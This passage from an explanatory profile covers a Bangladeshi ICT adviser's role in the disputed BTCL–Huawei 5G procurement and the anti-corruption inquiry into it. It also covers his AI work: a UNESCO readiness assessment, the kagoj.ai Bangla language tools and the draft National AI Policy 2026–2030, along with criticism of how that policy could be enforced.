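GNI's complaint about haste applies to all four laws. The ministry took comments on the telecom draft for about ten days in November 2025, without notice or an official English translation, and then revised it without consulting again. Taiyeb had a deadline because the interim government was about to end. That explains the speed of the last few months better than it explains why no reasons were published for rejecting suggestions.

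### The BTCL 5G project

Licences are only one opportunity for corruption in telecoms. Another is procurement, and the main accusation against Taiyeb concerns a contract he inherited.

In February 2022, Hasina's government approved a Tk 1,059 crore project (a crore is ten million) to prepare BTCL's fibre network for 5G. The project's equipment multiplies a fibre's capacity by sending many wavelengths of light down it, and BTCL leases that capacity to internet providers. Huawei, ZTE and Nokia bid to supply the equipment. None met the full technical specification, but the evaluation committee passed all three.

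BTCL's managing director, Asaduzzaman Chowdhury, rejected the evaluation and called for a new tender, and the minister agreed. The ministry's telecom secretary, who chaired BTCL's board, pressed Chowdhury to reverse course and removed him in October 2023, according to The Daily Star's *Penalised for going by the book*. BTCL then gave the bidders less than 48 hours' notice before opening their financial offers, although its tender required seven days. It awarded Huawei the contract for Tk 326 crore within a week, as The Daily Star's *BTCL's Tk 463Cr 5G Project* documented. The head of the evaluation committee said the committee had followed all the rules in assessing the offers.

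The network's size was also disputed. Engineers at BUET had estimated that 26 terabits per second would be enough until 2030, but BTCL was buying 126. (Press reports usually write "terabytes".) The smaller network would have cost about Tk 165 crore, half as much as the larger one.

Nahid Islam stopped the purchase after Hasina's fall and ordered an inquiry, but accounts of its result conflict. The Mirror Asia's *Efforts on to restart BTCL's 5G project amid corruption probe* (2025) reports that a government committee found irregularities and improper interference by the former minister. The Financial Express' *BTCL's 5G project stalls amid controversy*, which is favourable to the project, says a fact-finding report for Nahid concluded that BTCL had followed procurement law. A separate committee set up by BTCL's board found numerous anomalies and recommended further investigation.

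The ACC decided on 9 January 2025 to investigate, according to Prothom Alo's *BTCL's 5-G project*. The Star's *Bangladesh government aide pushes 5G project amid graft probe* (2025) puts the decision on 9 May, but January fits better because BTCL's outside lawyers were already warning in early April about buying during an investigation.

Taiyeb met the ACC's chairman on 13 April and gave him a letter asking for a favourable opinion on the purchase. The contract called for engineers to test the equipment at Huawei's factory before it was shipped, but the Chief Adviser's Office refused to approve the trip. On 25 May, the ministry, citing Taiyeb's instructions, wrote to BTCL saying that Huawei should ship the equipment and experts could check it later. BTCL forwarded the letter to Huawei, which shipped the equipment.

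On 18 June, the ACC told the ministry that it had preliminary evidence of breaches of procurement law and that continuing might be illegal. Four days later, Taiyeb wrote to the ACC chairman again, arguing that the project was in the national interest and asking for his cooperation. He proposed making payment conditional on experts confirming that the equipment suited 5G and would last 12 years. He also said a ban on foreign trips paid for by suppliers had made the factory test impossible. The Star found that the ban continued an earlier circular that allowed technical experts to travel for such tests, and that Taiyeb had not mentioned that the ministry's own request had been refused.

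The newspaper Kalbela published the story on 6 July under a headline about a letter "to stop the ACC". Jakir (2025) defended Taiyeb the same day in *Ticking all the boxes, missing the whole point*. He accepted that the letter was news but argued that Kalbela had distorted it, because Taiyeb had made a financial case for continuing the project and not tried to obstruct the investigation. An ACC deputy director, Akhtarul Islam, also said that nothing in the letter could influence the inquiry. They are right about the headline, because Taiyeb wanted the purchase to go ahead alongside the investigation and said publicly that the ACC should pursue those responsible.

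Iftekharuzzaman, the head of Transparency International Bangladesh, told The Star that Taiyeb had no authority to interfere in a project under investigation and that the letter was a clear conflict of interest. He wanted an independent review of costs and benefits before any decision. He also told Prothom Alo that pushing the purchase facilitated corruption.

At a press conference on 7 July, Taiyeb replied that he had asked for help and had not issued an order, that no one in his ministry was corrupt, and that abandoning the project would waste about Tk 600 crore. DigiBanglaTech's *BTCL's 5G Readiness Project Under Scrutiny* (2025) quotes him as saying that the ministry had only reviewed documents and sought the ACC's cooperation. That accurately describes his dealings with the ACC but omits the May letter about shipping the equipment, which mattered more in practice.

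The Tk 600 crore figure is also doubtful. In the Financial Express account, about half is the equipment contract and half is a related BTCL network that can't work without it. Jakir presents the same figure as the extra cost of a new tender, on top of the money already committed. Taiyeb said Tk 290 crore had been spent through an irrevocable letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a supplier who presents the right documents. But bankers told Prothom Alo that no one had yet submitted import documents, so no payment was due. The commitment was a real problem, but the money had not been paid. The related network would sit unused until BTCL bought suitable equipment from some supplier, which would be costly but not a total loss.

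He had a stronger case against BUET's estimate, which left out cached data, the copies of popular videos and pages that companies store inside the country. This data still has to travel over domestic fibre, and he said that including it brought Bangladesh's current use to 35–36 terabits. But his forecast of 175 terabits by 2036 doesn't match the 34 percent annual growth he gave. At that rate, demand would pass 175 in about six years and approach 900 by 2036. Reaching 175 in 2036 implies annual growth of about 16 percent. Either rate supports buying more than 26 terabits, but neither shows that BTCL, with roughly 30 percent of the market, needed 126.

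The Financial Express reported in mid-2025 that the letter of credit had been cancelled and the project remained stalled. In September 2026, The Daily Observer's *Interim govt advisers face fresh ACC scrutiny for graft* (2026) listed allegations against Taiyeb over the Huawei project, including that he had pressured a bank manager and that there were irregularities in importing the equipment. It reported no finding against him and left the ACC and the courts to decide whether evidence supported the claims.

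## What did he say and do about artificial intelligence?

Taiyeb's known statements about AI while head of the ministry date from his last three months there. He treated AI mainly as a tool for government offices, so he kept returning to his first priority, getting those offices' computer systems to exchange data. In those months he launched a set of Bangla-language AI tools, and his ministry published a draft national AI policy, which was not final when he left.

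### The readiness assessment

On 20 November 2025, Taiyeb was chief guest at the launch of Bangladesh's first AI readiness assessment. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, developed the assessment method, which reviews a country's laws, society, economy, education and technology. *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) reports that more than 60 countries have used it.

Taiyeb told the audience that decisions made now would shape Bangladeshi society for decades. BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025) adds that he praised the assessment for identifying how AI could strengthen government institutions without replacing human judgment, and how to protect the public's rights and prevent misuse. He was describing other people's work, so his remarks show what he chose to stress but contain few commitments of his own.

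The assessment found that Bangladesh had a good base in digital government and high public confidence in its online services. It also found unreliable internet and electricity outside Dhaka, little high-performance computing, and too few specialists in AI, cybersecurity and data protection. The New Nation's *Nat’l AI based report launched* mentions a persistent digital divide between men and women and between town and country. Wasif also lists fragmented government data and outdated curricula, and says teaching on AI ethics was "nearly absent". The assessment set out 15 priority actions. *Bangladesh’s AI Readiness* (2026), a separate study of universities, companies and government, reached similar conclusions about teaching and computing.

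In *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*, Jahangir, a member of a UNESCO network of AI ethics experts, drew more pessimistic conclusions from the same assessment. By his reading, public institutions had not changed their staffing, processes or oversight after repeated leaks of citizens' data, and trust in public digital systems was falling. This doesn't necessarily contradict the launch publicity, since trust can be high but falling. But the decline matters if the government wants people to accept decisions made with AI.

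Six days after the launch, Taiyeb spoke at a technology summit that the ICT Division organised with Huawei. Dhaka Tribune (2025) reported that he announced Bangladesh was working on a policy to regulate AI in government offices. He also said that digitisation had fallen short because agencies had not integrated their systems, and that the government was working on a central monitoring cell.

He gave no details of the AI rules. The only AI measure on the list he published on leaving office is the national AI policy, and his successor was still preparing guidelines for the public sector in July 2026. Taiyeb may have been referring to the national policy, or to a separate document that he never finished.

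Huawei was an awkward co-host because it was the supplier in the BTCL contract then under investigation, and its platform ran the government's first cloud. There is no evidence that it influenced the AI policy. The draft policy made "digital sovereignty" a central aim, but the state still depends on a foreign company's systems even when its data stays inside the country.

### Kagoj.ai and a Bangla language model

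On 15 December, Taiyeb launched kagoj.ai, a government website named after the Bengali word for paper. Its tools transcribe spoken Bangla, read text aloud, correct spelling, translate into English and turn pictures of printed pages into editable text. He said in The Daily Star's *AI-based Bangla platform Kagoj.ai launched* that most books in the country's libraries could not be searched and that converting them by hand took too much time and labour. The ICT Division had tested the speech tool in D-Nothi, the government's electronic filing system.

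Officials presented kagoj.ai as the first comprehensive AI platform for Bangla. According to DigiBanglaTech's *Bangla AI Boost* (2025), it came from a project that began under Hasina in 2016 and had grown in budget from Tk 159 crore to Tk 855.48 crore.

The early results were modest for that money. A few days before the launch, DigiBanglaTech found that each tool handled only 100 to 200 words at a time, that users could not upload text files and that transcription was still not accurate enough. The free monthly allowance covered an hour of speech or 50 scanned pages, so a library would need six months to convert a 300-page book unless it asked for more credits. Taiyeb said that about 4,000 people had tried the platform over two weeks with good results, but he gave no error rates.

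His promise to open the platform's API was more useful. An API lets other programs use a tool directly, so a library or software company could process documents in bulk without the website. He also promised to release the source code, subject to security safeguards.

He said the next phase would be a Bangla large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. BSS's *First Bangla AI platform ‘Kagoj.ai’ launched* (2025) reported his plan to collect 10,000 minutes of speech from each of the country's ethnic communities. TBS Graduates' *AI-based Bangla platform Kagoj.ai and Julai font launched* reported him saying that the project had already collected 10,000 minutes from nearly 40 languages. The first version works out to about 167 hours for each language, and the second to an average of about four. Four hours would preserve a sample of a language but would be very little for training speech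 recognition. The Bangla model was only at the feasibility-study stage.

### How the draft policy works

The draft National AI Policy 2026–2030 became public in January 2026, and the government invited comments on the 28th, about two weeks before the election. Hasan's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* describes rules that sort AI systems into four classes by risk: prohibited, high, limited and low.

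The prohibited uses include social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The draft also bans deepfakes intended to disrupt elections and, according to Wasif, AI-enabled weapons. Hasan says it bans "indiscriminate" biometric surveillance, while Wasif says it bans real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces. The difference matters because a ban on real-time use alone could still let the police run face recognition on recorded footage.

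High-risk systems include those used in healthcare, policing, employment and credit. For example, a bank could use an AI system to decide which shopkeepers get loans, but only under conditions. If the system also marked people down for their political posts or their friends, it would start to look like social scoring, which the draft bans.

Before using the system, the bank would need an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom the system might harm and how. If it relied on mobile payment records, for example, it might reject more women because fewer women are online. *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh* (Policzer, Mohamed and Moriarity, 2026) recommends assessing government systems before and after they go into use. That would make sense for the bank too, since some errors would appear only once real customers applied.

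The bank would also need people to supervise the system. If the system refused a shopkeeper a loan, she could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. If the refusal harmed her, the draft would make the bank strictly liable as the organisation using the system, which means it would be responsible even if it had intended no harm and taken reasonable care. She would still have to show that the system caused her loss, which could be difficult if a human loan officer might also have refused her.

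An Independent Oversight Committee could audit the system for bias and recommend its suspension. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) describes the committee's powers as quasi-judicial, but in Hasan's account it can only recommend, so someone else would presumably have to order the suspension.

For now, few of these protections would help the shopkeeper. A policy guides the government and does not normally create a right to sue. Parliament would have to pass an act to set up the committee, and under the draft, a permanent AI act would replace the policy only in 2030. *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি*, in the Bengali newspaper Naya Diganta, described a full law as unlikely before 2028 and warned of a long legal gap.

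Under the draft, the government would also develop the national Bangla language model and buy GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, for researchers and agencies to share at the National Data Center. An AI Innovation Fund would provide Tk 200–250 crore through 2030 for research, development and commercial products. That is less than a third of the budget of the project behind kagoj.ai, which suggests that the fund would have little left for these purposes if it also had to pay for a large model.

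Wasif objects that the draft offers no strategy for producing AI that works in Bangla. A cheaper option for public services is for government buyers to require, as Policzer and colleagues want, that AI systems work in Bangla, regional dialects and minority languages, whoever makes them. According to MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank*, the World Bank also thinks Bangladesh can gain from adapting existing AI without developing frontier models. A national model could still be worthwhile for preserving the language or handling sensitive records, but the state can offer services in Bangla without one.

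### Whose views are in the draft?

The draft came from Taiyeb's ministry, but he may not have written or chosen its provisions. Nazam Laila, a researcher who completed a PhD at SOAS in London in 2025, co-drafted and edited it with other experts, according to SOAS. Her thesis examined whether digital platforms in Bangladesh brought workers economic freedom or a new form of colonial exploitation. She said the team wanted young Bangladeshis to "build, own, and govern" AI systems instead of only consuming foreign technology. The draft's emphasis on sovereignty fits her research closely, although others may have wanted it too.

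The draft also covers subjects on which Taiyeb's own views are harder to find. It warns that automation could threaten up to 60.8 percent of garment jobs, or about 2.7 million workers, and proposes AI lessons from grades 8 and 9. It would bar the government from labelling political speech, criticism or journalism as harmful AI content, but critics told Naya Diganta that its clauses on deepfakes and misinformation are vague and could still be used to suppress dissent.

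A brief search in English and Bengali found no statement Taiyeb made while in office on deepfakes, AI and jobs, AI surveillance or the risks of more advanced AI. The search could easily have missed speeches, television interviews and Facebook posts, so this is not evidence that he lacked views or avoided the subjects. He had already written a book on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2020.

### His case for the policy

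Taiyeb gave his fullest explanation of the draft in Hasan's report, printed in The Daily Star (2026) on 26 January. He gave three goals: preparing institutions, universities and industry for AI, making government more efficient, and improving services to citizens. He said the ministry was giving researchers and companies better access to data and building exchanges between government systems so that AI could solve practical problems. A Bangla model, he said, would make local knowledge searchable. He also said the new laws on cybersecurity and data protection were closing many of the gaps identified in the UNESCO assessment.

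Hasina's government had published an AI policy draft in 2024 but never finalised it. Taiyeb said the country needed a new draft because the old one dealt mainly with infrastructure, while his addressed practical problems in delivering services.

That is a poor description of the 2024 draft. The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns* reported that the draft aimed to make public services more efficient and accessible through AI. It also covered ethics, skills and research, and planned an independent centre of excellence and a national advisory council. Two days after Taiyeb's comments appeared, his ministry gave almost the opposite reason. In a press release summarised in DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), it called the earlier policy "largely service-oriented" and said the new one put the foundations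 first.

A better argument for starting again was the criticism in The Daily Star's *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* that the 2024 draft was weaker in some respects than the more detailed rules in the EU and China. The new draft partly answers that criticism by specifying banned uses and making someone liable for harm.

Md Ashraful Goni, who teaches at Stony Brook University in New York, praised the new draft for putting ethical governance ahead of rapid commercialisation. But he told Hasan that strong rules without enough technical capacity could slow innovation, and that impact assessments and central oversight could burden young companies.

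The burden on a startup would depend on its product. A startup selling a spelling checker would probably face few requirements. A startup that lends money, however, might have to pay for an assessment before it had much income, and a successful claim under strict liability could ruin it, whereas a large bank would absorb the cost. The draft also proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under supervision.

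Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, doubt that the state could enforce the rules at all. They count seven regulatory bodies in the draft and expect the new data authority to start with about a dozen officials from the ICT Division, most with no background in machine learning. They note that even in the EU, only eight of 27 member states had formally named their enforcement bodies despite an August 2025 deadline. They would have the government begin with databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants and rules for two or three sectors.

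Taiyeb agreed with these critics that connecting databases was a priority. But his reply to the UNESCO findings relied mostly on new laws, and a data protection law does not provide people who can inspect a bank's lending model. The lack of capacity also worsens the problem Goni raised. If the state can't check who has done an assessment, careless companies will skip the expense that careful ones pay.

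### What became of the draft

The ICT secretary, Shish Haider Chowdhury, said in late December 2025 that the national AI policy would be ready before the election (DigiBanglaTech, *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election*, 2025). On 4 February 2026, he told a conference in Kuwait that he hoped to have it in place that month (Hossain, *Bangladesh hints at AI policy at DCO meet*, 2026). The policy was still a draft when Taiyeb listed his achievements on 15 February.

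The BNP government did not adopt the draft quickly either. The Financial Express (2026) reported that Taiyeb's successor, Fakir Mahbub Anam, told a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July that Bangladesh was formulating a "human-centric" AI policy, and promised AI centres of excellence across the country. The report did not make clear whether he meant to revise Taiyeb's draft or replace it, but three days later Naya Diganta was still discussing the 2026–2030 text as the government's proposed policy.

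No later report of the domestic AI policy's adoption has been found. On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted by consensus a resolution on AI and human rights that Bangladesh had led, according to bdnews24.com (2026). Bangladesh's mission in Geneva handled the resolution under the foreign ministry's direction, separately from the domestic policy.
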